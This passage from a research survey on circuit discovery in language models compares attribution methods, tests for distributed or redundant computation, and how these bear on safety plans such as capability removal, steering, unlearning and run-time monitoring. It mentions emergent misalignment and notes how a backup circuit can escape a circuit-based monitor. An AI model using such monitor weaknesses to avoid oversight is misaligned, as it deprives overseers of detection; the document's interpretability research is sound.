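| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Real ablation of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Real ablation gave the best circuits in GPT-2 small, but in a network designed to have a small circuit, it ranked that circuit's edges worse than random scores did. Oddly, EAP did better, although it only estimates what real ablation measures. In pairs with one edge from the circuit and one from outside it, EAP ranked the circuit edge first 73% of the time, while real ablation did so 28% of the time. The two methods therefore order at least 45% of these pairs differently, even though the circuit is small.

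Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. They used fewer examples for real ablations because these are slow, and the effect of ablating one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating several. Too few examples would normally pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it. However, this is a single model, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so chance has some influence and differences as small as the one between 0.71 and 0.74 mean little.

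An AUROC of 0.81, the best in the table, is well above chance, but two methods that achieve it could still return almost entirely different circuits. Suppose 1% of a network's edges belong to the circuit, and a method's scores for edges inside and outside it follow two bell curves of equal width. At that AUROC, the top 1% of edges would contain only about 13% of the circuit, and two such methods with independent errors would have an overlap of about 0.01. If the circuit made up a fifth of the network, each method would find about half of it, and the overlap would be about 0.2.

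The success of combined methods is indirect evidence that some of the disagreement is error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that ensembles, which combine several sets of scores, did particularly well in an open competition on MIB, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Averaging scores helps only if they contain different mistakes. However, the competition measured faithfulness in ordinary models, so the amount of error in each method is still unknown.

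### Planted circuits may be too clean

A low rate of disagreement on planted circuits would apply to ordinary language models only if their circuits were about as easy to find. Gupta and colleagues' measurements suggest they are harder to find. In 11 of the 16 InterpBench models, replacing any one component of the circuit changed the answer on essentially every input. Replacing a component outside the circuit changed it on at most 9% of inputs. They ran the same kind of test on IOI in GPT-2 small, leaving out the first MLP block. Replacing the median component in the hand-found circuit gave a wrong answer on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 0.8% for the median component outside it. Part of that 0.8% may be mistakes the intact model also makes, since it preferred the wrong name on 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' prompts.

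An error of one percentage point can reverse the order of 1.4% and 0.8%, but not of 100% and 9%. Methods will therefore agree more on the planted circuits even if GPT-2 small's circuit is just as small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the IOI circuit may be more spread out or more redundant than the planted ones. The self-repair described earlier would lower the effects of single ablations in this way.

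Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, on IOI, different combinations of method and measure find different incomplete sets of heads, and none recovers the whole circuit found by hand. If that circuit is correct, the methods disagree even though the circuit is small. But that circuit's status is in dispute, so using it to estimate how often methods disagree on small circuits would be circular.

Planted circuits can also make methods look worse than they are. The tiny gradients that hurt EAP in InterpBench came from an unusual kind of training, and EAP does well on many of MIB's ordinary models. Tests on planted circuits could overrate some methods and underrate others.

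Researchers also may not know the planted circuits perfectly. When Gupta and colleagues kept each true circuit and replaced everything outside it with averages, accuracy was between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks, 53% on one of the two numerical tasks, and zero on the other, where an answer had to be within 0.05 to count. A researcher who didn't already know the true circuit might have rejected it as unfaithful. Gupta and colleagues point out that averaging so many components at once can push a model into states it never normally reaches. But their training replaced outside components only one at a time, which would not have penalized two components that back each other up. For later InterpBench models, they replaced a random half of the outside components together to discourage such backups.

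### Models trained with few weights

Weight-sparse transformers avoid some of this artificiality because nobody chooses their circuits in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so training favours small circuits.

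The researchers then used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance on each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were made up of single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The same behaviour can therefore have a much smaller circuit in one network than in another, so whether it is distributed depends on the network as well as the task.

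One circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quote, has 12 units and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotes and another distinguishes the two types. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit is part of what the model does, and the evidence doesn't depend on any choice of ablation.

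Methods can disagree even on these models. Gao and colleagues also ranked units by a gradient estimate and kept the top ones, but this required much larger circuits than the learned mask did at every level of performance. So at the size of the learned circuit, the gradient method must have chosen a different and less effective set of units. The choice of ablation matters too. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Substituting activations from the other prompt would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, because the name doesn't change. Substituting averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would reveal it. The bracket circuit also has some redundancy, since attention in layers 2 and 3 writes nearly the same signal to the same channel. The researchers simplified the circuit by removing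 layer 3 and amplifying layer 2.

The replication discussed earlier casts doubt on the pruned circuits, but not on the sparse training. In one of its circuits for choosing between "he" and "she", the important attention head attends to all words equally, whereas in the intact model it attends strongly to the name. Pruning had removed the parts that direct the head's attention, and the circuit worked without them because the signals the head copied were weak everywhere except at the name. Such a circuit is small and easy to understand, but it misses a step that the model takes. The replication mostly replaced activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may have this problem to a lesser degree.

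*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of pruned circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. This suggests that the network itself has a simpler structure, not just the circuits that pruning produces. A task could still have more than one circuit, because a weight can take part in many circuits, and sparse training did not merge the circuits for different sentence templates in the experiment described earlier.

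### Subnetworks of random networks

A learned mask can even find working circuits in untrained networks. The replication cites earlier work on image tasks in which researchers got good performance from networks with random weights by learning only which parts to keep. This differs from the better-known *lottery ticket hypothesis*, in which researchers train the subnetwork after finding it.

This is possible because random connections can be combined in so many ways. Twenty random numbers, for example, have more than a million subsets, so one subset will usually have a sum very close to any target of moderate size. In roughly the same way, a search among many random connections can keep a combination that behaves like a trained one.

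Two searches of a random network could also return different circuits that both work. Their low overlap would not show that the network had two mechanisms or a distributed one.

### Agreement on distributed mechanisms

We also don't know the other rate in Bayes' rule, which is how often methods disagree when the computation is distributed. No published study appears to have planted a distributed mechanism in a network and measured whether methods agree about it. The 90% in the opening example is a guess, and it may be too high.

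Methods can agree about a distributed network just because they break ties the same way. In the ten-part network described earlier, all the parts tie. If two methods break ties by keeping whichever part comes first in the list, both will return parts 1 and 2, for an overlap of 1.

Ties affect measured overlap in practice. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' top ten attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but much less when ties were broken at random. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was sometimes close to that of random circuits. They compared two models rather than two methods, but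 a fixed tie-breaking rule could also inflate agreement between any two methods that leave many units tied.

The existing results suggest that some disagreements are stronger evidence of distributed computation than others. Three different methods agreed completely on the compiled models, and repeated ACDC searches largely agreed in Bayat Makou and colleagues' test with two known mechanisms. If such methods found two faithful circuits with little overlap in an ordinary model, the disagreement would be harder to dismiss. Disagreement between a method and a poor approximation of it is much weaker evidence, because it also occurs in networks with small planted circuits. Most published comparisons, including the one between EAP-IG and RelP, fall between these cases.

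InterpBench's training procedure could probably be adapted to produce networks whose computation is known to be distributed. Researchers could assign one step of a program to many heads and penalize the model whenever a few of those heads could perform the step alone. They could then run the same methods on these networks and on sparse ones of the same size to measure how often the methods disagree on each kind, at least for small models.

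## Tests that separate redundant, mixed and distributed computation

When two methods find different circuits for the same task, a researcher can compare the circuits' edges and also ablate each circuit, their union and the rest of the network. The five explanations predict different results from these ablations, as long as both methods used the same units, type of ablation and prompts.

### Faithfulness against size

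A *size curve* shows how faithful a circuit becomes as it grows. The researcher ranks the edges, then keeps the top $k$ and ablates the rest for many values of $k$. If one small circuit does the task, faithfulness should jump to nearly 1 once $k$ is large enough to include it. If $n$ edges contribute equally and their effects add up, faithfulness at size $k$ is $k/n$.

Interchangeable circuits can also produce a sharp rise, since any one of them is enough. With several mechanisms, the curve should rise in stages as the researcher adds each mechanism's edges. A feature spread over many neurons produces the same slow climb as distributed computation, at least until the researcher analyzes the network in units other than neurons.

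Measuring circuit size at only one faithfulness target can mislead. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on IOI. The ordinary model needed fewer edges to reach 70% faithfulness, and the two models were level at 80–85%. At 90%, however, the ordinary model needed 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model 1,000, and at 95% they needed 16,000 and 2,000. The ordinary model seems to do most of the task with a small set of edges and the rest with a much larger set, so whether it looks sparse depends on the target.

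*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) compares audio and text circuits at one size, measured as a share of components, in models that accept both speech and text. The audio circuits were generally less faithful, and the paper suggests that audio processing is more distributed. But the audio circuits would also be less faithful if their components were ranked less accurately or if the audio prompts used several mechanisms.

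Testing every subset removes the doubt about ranking. Yavuz did this for his groups of 12 neurons, and on the *Lion King* question the effect grew smoothly as he replaced more neurons. A bad ranking can't explain that result, but 12 neurons are a tiny part of the model.

*Sparse or Dense?* (2026) estimates that computation in language models is fairly dense overall and that its density varies strongly with the input. Averaging a curve over many prompts could therefore hide that it rises sharply for some prompts and slowly for others.

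### Removing circuits one at a time and together

Suppose two methods find circuits A and B, and a researcher ablates each circuit separately, then both together. If A and B are interchangeable, the network should still perform the task without either one but fail without both. If they are noisy versions of one small circuit, ablating either should do about as much damage as ablating both, because each contains steps the task requires. If the computation is distributed, the damage should grow roughly with the number of edges removed.

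Adding the faithfulness of a circuit to that of the rest of the network makes the results easier to interpret:

$$f(C)+f(M\setminus C).$$

If parts 1 and 2 are the circuit in the ten-part networks described earlier, the sum is 1 + 0 in the sparse network, 1 + 1 in the redundant one and 0.2 + 0.8 in the distributed one. A sum well above 1 therefore suggests redundancy, while a sum well below 1 suggests that the circuit and the remainder each lack something the other has, as when the circuit contains only one of two necessary parts.

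*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports similar measurements for 16 story-like prompts. Circuits of 20 neurons reproduced an average of 101% of the model's probability for the next word, and removing them left a median of 12%. For some prompts, however, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, yet removing it still left much of the probability, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. Chen and colleagues' 2025 analysis of logic gates predicts this pattern, because a fully faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, while a fully complete one needs them all. Both kinds of circuit need every edge of an ADDER gate.

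When the rest of the network fails without the circuit, the evidence is weaker. In *Query Circuits* (2025), which finds a circuit for one prompt at a time, the rest of the network was about equally unfaithful whichever method had chosen the circuit, even though the circuits themselves differed in faithfulness. To interpret the damage from an ablation, researchers need to compare it with the damage from removing random sets of components of the same size.

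The result of such a comparison can depend on what replaces the removed outputs. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept a named set of attention heads and replaced the outputs of the others. In one version of the test, keeping a random set of heads, or none, did no worse than keeping the named ones. When the replacements came from other prompts, the named heads closed 59% of the gap between keeping no heads and running the full model on one kind of label and 51% on another, while random heads closed almost none of it.

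Yavuz found the opposite pattern in an experiment on capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values on questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, so zeroing them removed a signal the model relies on for every question. The experiment gave no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

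Researchers can also remove a circuit and search the rest of the model for another one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this in four models, removing the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and then running EAP-IG again. The best new circuits had a faithfulness near zero, which is good evidence against a separate, compact backup that EAP-IG could find. This result doesn't rule out alternatives at individual steps, and the paper notes that a larger, more spread-out backup could still exist.

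### Changing the prompts and the units

To see whether two circuits do the same computation, a researcher can run each on the prompts used to find the other. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) measure the faithfulness of task B's circuit on task A's prompts and their corrupted partners, so only the list of edges comes from task B. For circuits of a fixed size, they divide this faithfulness by that of A's own circuit, so a score of 1 means that B's circuit does as well as A's.

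In five models, this test and edge overlap together indicated that arithmetic circuits were largely separate from grammar circuits. The arithmetic circuits stayed similar when the numbers were written as words, but changed when the model had to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it.

Dividing the prompts is meaningless if a circuit fails on the prompts used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes one set of IOI results in which a circuit has a faithfulness of −0.12 on the name order used to find it and 0.20 on the other order. The search for that circuit failed, so we can't use these scores to tell whether the mechanism transfers.

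Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their transfer tests on models with two known mechanisms and compared every circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size. They calculated that the smallest advantage they could reliably detect on a circuit's own prompts was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They also kept only the selected edges. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the components involved raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 points, which would have made almost any circuit seem to transfer.

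Failure to transfer suggests that the task uses several mechanisms. The researcher can then regroup the prompts, for example by wording or by similar edge scores, and run both methods again within each group. If the methods agree much more than they do on random groups of the same size, the original task probably combined different mechanisms. But regrouping can also make a task easier, as happened when IOI prompts all had the same name order.

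If regrouping doesn't help, the researcher can repeat the search using neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights as the units. If both methods then find the same small circuit, that would suggest the original units were wrong. If they don't, a better dictionary of features might still reveal such a circuit.

### Many copies or a distributed code

Ablating one unit has almost no effect whether 200 units all do the same thing or each do something different and slightly useful. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) distinguishes these cases by measuring how many independent directions a layer's output needs.

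Let $h_i(t)$ be the activation of unit $i$ on token $t$, and $w_i$ the vector that the unit writes to the residual stream. Together the units add

$$y(t)=\sum_i h_i(t)\,w_i.$$

If the units are copies, each activation is the same signal $h(t)$ multiplied by some constant $c_i$, and the sum becomes

$$y(t)=h(t)\sum_i c_i w_i.$$

The output always lies along one direction, however many copies there are, so its *rank* is 1. Units with unrelated activations that write in different directions can produce output with a rank as high as the number of units, up to the width of the residual stream.

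Oskin tested a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. Each unit in its MLP blocks combines two signals, $A$ and $B$, both between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary MLP neuron has one input signal. Half the units compute $AB$, which is high only when both signals are present, and the rest compute $A(1-B)$, which is high when $A$ is present without $B$. Training also pushed the signals towards 0 or 1.

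Setting any single $AB$ unit to zero had almost no effect on how well the model predicted text. Setting all of them to zero in every layer raised the loss by 0.65 nats. Oskin then ablated the $AB$ units in one layer at a time and added back a rank-limited version of their combined output, increasing the rank until the model's performance recovered.

| | Layer 0 | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed to restore performance | 4 (for 95% of the effect) | About 256 |
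| Units involved in each operation | About 180 | 15–40 |
| Correlation of the best single unit with the operation | Above 0.9 | 0.4–0.7 |

Layer 0 therefore performs a few operations with many copies of each, while the late layers perform many operations that no single unit reproduces. The required rank rose steadily with depth.

How widely a computation was spread also depended on the kind of feature. In layer 10, Oskin compared the best single unit with the best weighted combination of all the units at detecting simple properties of a token. For newlines, the single unit had an AUROC of 1.00 and the combination 0.97. For capitalized words, the figures were 0.75 and 0.82. More abstract operations were spread across several units. One that responded to clause and sentence boundaries involved 21 units, none of which reproduced it alone.

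The rank of 256 doesn't show that any one behaviour is distributed. Oskin measured performance on general text, so the 256 directions could belong to many small mechanisms that the model uses on different tokens. Running the test on prompts for a single task would help rule this out.

The required rank of 256 may also be an overestimate. At each layer, a single direction accounted for 74–90% of the variance, but in layer 10 restoring the output at rank 1 recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance. If Oskin added directions in order of their variance, as this suggests, a few important directions with low variance would have been added late, which could have raised the required rank to 256.

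Low rank also doesn't always mean that the units are copies. In the ten-part distributed network, every part adds to the same output, so the rank is 1 even if the parts respond to different evidence. The correlation with the best single unit distinguishes copies from parts like these. But even a perfect correlation shows only that one copy carries the information. If 180 copies each supply a small part of the signal, one copy might be too weak to do the task. Layer 0 could then be redundant in what its units detect but distributed in how they produce their effect.

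Oskin trained each version of the model only once, and the training rewarded units that switch cleanly on and off. The test itself needs only activations and weights, so researchers could run it on ordinary transformers.

### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that each circuit contains a small part of the network and that the researcher measures the logit difference rather than accuracy, which can make a distributed computation look sparse.

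| Test | Unstable measurement | Several mechanisms | Interchangeable circuits | Wrong units | Distributed computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size curve | Sharp rise | Rise in stages | Sharp rise | Slow climb | Slow climb |
| Ablating each circuit alone | Task fails | Some prompts fail | Task survives | Partial damage | Partial damage |
| Ablating the union | Little further damage | More prompts fail | Task fails | Damage adds up | Damage adds up |
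| Running a circuit on other prompts for the task | Works | Fails on some | Works | Works equally poorly | Works equally poorly |
| Regrouping prompts | No change | Methods agree within groups | No change | No change | No change |
| Changing units | No change | No change | No change | Small circuit appears | Still no small circuit |
| Rank needed on the task | Low | Low within groups | Low | Low | Often high |

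Real results will rarely match one column exactly. A noisy ranking can flatten the size curve of a small circuit, and a network can have interchangeable parts at one step and a distributed computation at the next.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

The table requires a decision about when damage is "little" or a circuit "works". *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) replaces some of these judgements with statistical tests. Three are strict:

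- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The researchers allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence*: with the circuit ablated, the model's score on a prompt should have no statistical relationship to its score when intact.
- *Minimality*: every edge should matter. The researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. They counted an edge of the circuit as unnecessary if its removal didn't stand out against these.

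They applied the tests to two compiled models and four circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

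The induction and documentation circuits come from toy transformers, so neither circuit from GPT-2 small (greater-than and IOI) passed any of the strict tests. Both were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The researchers could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, without reducing its faithfulness.

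The tests don't show why a circuit fails. IOI could fail the independence test because of backup heads, because the hand analysis missed some edges, or because the computation is distributed. Passing can also be misleading. A circuit passes the equivalence test when the data show no significant difference, and the independence test when they show no significant relationship. Both results are more likely with few prompts, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real difference or relationship.

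Later work improves the comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same search on randomized versions of the network, for example with shuffled weights. If $B$ randomized networks give scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the real one gives $T$, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 99 randomized networks yields a circuit as faithful as the real network's, the p-value is 0.01. This test is especially useful for learned masks, which can find working circuits in untrained networks. A low p-value shows that the result depends on what the network learned, but the network may still have many faithful circuits.

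Random circuits used for comparison must also match the real circuits in size. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, real circuits were more stable than random ones at a fixed size, as described earlier, but seemed less stable when the analysis pooled all sizes. In the pooled analysis, pairs of real circuits led to different claims about the mechanism 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits. Pooling lowered the random figure because random circuits with more than 1,000 edges touched all 156 components of GPT-2 small and so always led to the same claim.

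*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies a weakness in testing edges individually. A circuit can fail when it loses any one part but work when it loses several. Suppose three parts contribute 3.5, 1 and −1 to a logit difference that must stay near 3.5. Removing the second part gives 2.5 and removing the third gives 4.5, so the circuit looks minimal, but removing both gives 3.5 again because the first part is enough on its own.

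### An invented case

Suppose a model converts times such as 15:00 to the 12-hour clock, with an average logit difference of 4.0 in favor of the right hour. Two methods each return a circuit of 500 of the model's 32,000 edges. The circuits overlap by 0.2, far more than the 0.008 expected by chance. But reruns of each method overlap by 0.85, so noise probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the methods.

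Faithfulness rises quickly to 0.6 at 500 edges, then slowly to 0.9 at 8,000. Ablating either circuit lowers the average logit difference from 4.0 to about 1.7, and ablating both lowers it to 1.4, so neither circuit can fully replace the other. The two-stage curve suggests mixed computation, so the researcher tests groups of prompts separately and finds that the circuits work well for morning times but poorly for afternoon ones.

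That makes sense, because the model can copy the hour from 09:00 but has to subtract 12 from 15:00. When run on the morning prompts alone, the two methods each return about 200 edges, with an overlap of 0.7 and a faithfulness of 0.9. Splitting the data into random halves doesn't produce this improvement. The results indicate a small circuit for morning times, though its exact boundary is uncertain.

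The two new 500-edge circuits for the afternoon prompts still overlap by only 0.08, and each has a faithfulness of 0.2. Ablating either lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.2, and ablating both lowers it to 2.5, so the combined drop of 1.5 is close to the 1.6 expected if the effects were additive. Each circuit's faithfulness and that of the remaining network sum to 1, whereas interchangeable circuits would have given a sum near 2. Regrouping the prompts further changes none of this, so either the analysis uses the wrong units or the computation is distributed.

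The researcher then runs the low-rank test on the afternoon prompts. In the layer with the largest effect, three directions are enough to restore 95% of the performance, but no neuron has a correlation above 0.4 with any of them. The neurons are therefore not copies of one another. They might jointly represent a few features, such as "subtract 12", which would make the circuit small when counted in features instead of neurons. Or each neuron might respond to different evidence and add a little to the same answer, which would make the computation distributed even though its output has a low rank.

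A search over learned features reaches a faithfulness of only 0.5, and much of the remaining effect is in the part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct. A better dictionary could settle the question by finding the missing features, but if it didn't find them, both explanations would remain possible.

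## Safety plans that depend on a localized mechanism

Only some safety plans need a small circuit. To delete a dangerous capability, a developer has to deal with every part of the network that can produce it. But a developer can sometimes make a model's answers more truthful by pushing its activations in a particular direction, without knowing which parts compute the answer.

Suppose a model can give the same hazardous answer through either of two small circuits, A and B.

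- *Removal* deletes or rewrites the mechanism. Deleting A achieves nothing while B remains.
- *Steering* adds a vector to the model's activations. It can work before anyone has found A or B, as long as both pass their results through the place where the push applies.
- *Monitoring* watches part of the network while the model runs. An alarm on A works if A is active every time the model gives the answer, and fails if B sometimes does the job alone.
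- *Certification* concludes from an unsuccessful search that the model has no such mechanism. A search that ablates one part at a time would find nothing here, because the answer survives the loss of either circuit.
- *Confinement* makes training put the capability in a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete. Nobody has to find A or B, but neither may form outside that part.

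The five explanations for disagreement between methods therefore threaten different plans:

| Plan | Unstable measurement | Several mechanisms | Interchangeable circuits | Wrong units | Distributed computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Works | Misses some prompts | Fails unless all are disabled | Side effects | Damages much of the network |
| Steering | Works | May fail on some prompts | Works after the circuits meet | Works | Can work |
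| Monitoring | Works | Misses some prompts | Misses a circuit that takes over | False alarms | No small part to watch |
| Certification | Needs more data | Needs every kind of prompt | Needs joint ablations | Needs better units | Fails |
| Confinement | Works | Needs labels for each kind of text | Fails if a copy forms elsewhere | Works | Works |

A developer can remove a single small circuit even when measurements of its exact boundary are unstable, because the circuit usually stops working once it loses most of its parts.

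### Removing or editing a mechanism

Researchers first tested the link between finding and changing a mechanism on single facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, located facts with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model loses the fact, and then restores the activations at one layer. For a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect of a layer is the share of the loss that restoring it recovers:

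$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

The researchers then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block, to replace each fact with a false one. If the best place to edit a fact is the place that stores it, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

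ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods. They also designed a version of the editing task that matched causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted success on that version, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

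One likely reason is that ROME only has to make the new answer stronger than the old one. It could do that by editing a layer that never stored the fact, leaving the old mechanism in place. With circuits A and B, a strong enough new answer would override both without removing either. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and even weaker evidence that the edit removed the fact from the network.

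Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge instead of overriding it, and many begin by locating it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of locating facts about fictitious authors in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each method chose a tenth of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream, and unlearning could change only those. In both models, choosing a tenth at random gave a better trade-off between forgetting the facts and keeping other knowledge than using the methods' choices.

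The three methods might have selected the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built a test in which the right ones were known. They trained each model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the facts it should later forget while updating only a random tenth of the vectors. Restricting unlearning to that tenth worked no better than restricting it to a different random tenth. This held for four unlearning methods in both models, with every p-value above 0.3.

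The second tenth had not changed while the model learned the facts, so it could not have stored them. Changing it still stopped the model from giving the answers, presumably by cancelling the signal from the first tenth. In another test on one model, the researchers trained each tenth to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the facts, and the two did about equally well.

Knowledge that a model has only suppressed might come back. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) tested this by having models with 1 and 7 billion parameters memorize the personal details of invented people. Training on those details could change only certain weights, so the researchers knew where the details were stored. They then scored how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, where 1 is perfect targeting and 0.5 is none. On email addresses in the smaller model, the strongest ordinary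 method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a method given the correct locations in advance scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the method that was given the locations.

The researchers then trained the models further on other people's details and counted how many of the forgotten details returned. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, while two methods that select their own locations leaked many. SimNPO limited leaks of numeric details as well as the informed method did. The informed method also had a different training objective from the others, so this comparison isolates the effect of location less cleanly than Lee and colleagues' did.

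The two studies are compatible if location matters little for stopping a model from giving an answer but more for erasing the knowledge behind it. Testing only a model's answers would miss that difference. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* for inspecting the parameters as well.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) got better results by choosing which step of a mechanism to change. When a model names an athlete's sport, some MLP blocks first look up the sport and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. They expected methods that score components by their effect on the output to favour the extraction step. Changing that step could leave the sport in the stream, where the model might still retrieve it when asked another kind of question.

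The researchers found the lookup step by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations and finding the layers where its accuracy at identifying the sport rose rapidly. They then edited the facts by training only the MLP blocks in those layers. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions than edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. The old answers also returned more slowly, or not at all, when the researchers retrained the models on half of the original facts. Edits to the components chosen for their effect on the output often did no better than training the whole model.

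Removal may therefore not need a complete list of circuits. If A and B extract an answer in different ways but depend on the same lookup, disabling the lookup disables both. However, Guo and colleagues built on earlier manual studies of how models recall facts, and most behaviours that matter for safety have no such analysis.

A shared step may also serve unrelated tasks, as most parts of component circuits do. Even the parts that these circuits don't share are rarely specific to one task. Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. The damage was selective only for addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 25% for the other tasks. For each remaining task, ablating these components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

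### Steering along a direction

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, distinguish understanding a model from controlling it. Their main example of control without full understanding is steering, which needs a direction in activation space along which the behaviour changes predictably, at least for activations similar to those the model is producing. The behaviour doesn't have to be computed by a small set of components.

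Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a successful edit can be poor evidence of where a behavior is localized. They started with an existing method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method trains a classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and picks the 16 heads whose classifiers do best. It then adds to each chosen head's output a vector pointing from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. Steering the chosen heads this way worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

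The researchers then optimized the edits instead of calculating them from averages. Random heads were then often as good as the chosen ones, and both came close to matching fine-tuning across all the model's layers. The researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and the classifiers had done poorly on all five.

Steering toward truthfulness works at many places in the network, which is convenient for someone who only wants truthful answers. But this also makes successful steering weak evidence of where the model normally computes truthfulness. An optimized edit can add a computation of its own, much as a learned mask can select a working circuit from an untrained network.

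Steering has also worked on a less specific kind of behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a direction for this behaviour from one fine-tuned model. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other datasets also suppressed their misalignment. This doesn't show that the behaviour has a single circuit, because two circuits that compute different things could write to the same direction, and so could a thousand neurons that each contribute a little.

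Steering is more vulnerable to differences in phrasing. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* suggests judging how far to trust an intervention by how similar the circuits for different phrasings are. Li and Subramani think overlap between circuits for different tasks matters less when intervening on directions than on whole components, because intervening on a direction can leave most of a component's output unchanged. A developer would still have to test the direction on phrasings that weren't used to choose it.

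### Watching a mechanism at run time

A monitor built on a circuit needs units that take part whenever the behaviour occurs and not otherwise. Some components meet the first condition. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits, on average 38.5% of the components in a prompt's circuit were in the circuit for every other prompt of the task. But an alarm on these components would keep going off during other tasks. Neurons are more task-specific, but almost none were in the circuits for 85% or more of a task's prompts, so an alarm on a few of them would miss many cases.

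Finished models may be harder to monitor this way than partly trained ones. In one model, OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani found that the share of units that recurred across prompts peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined.

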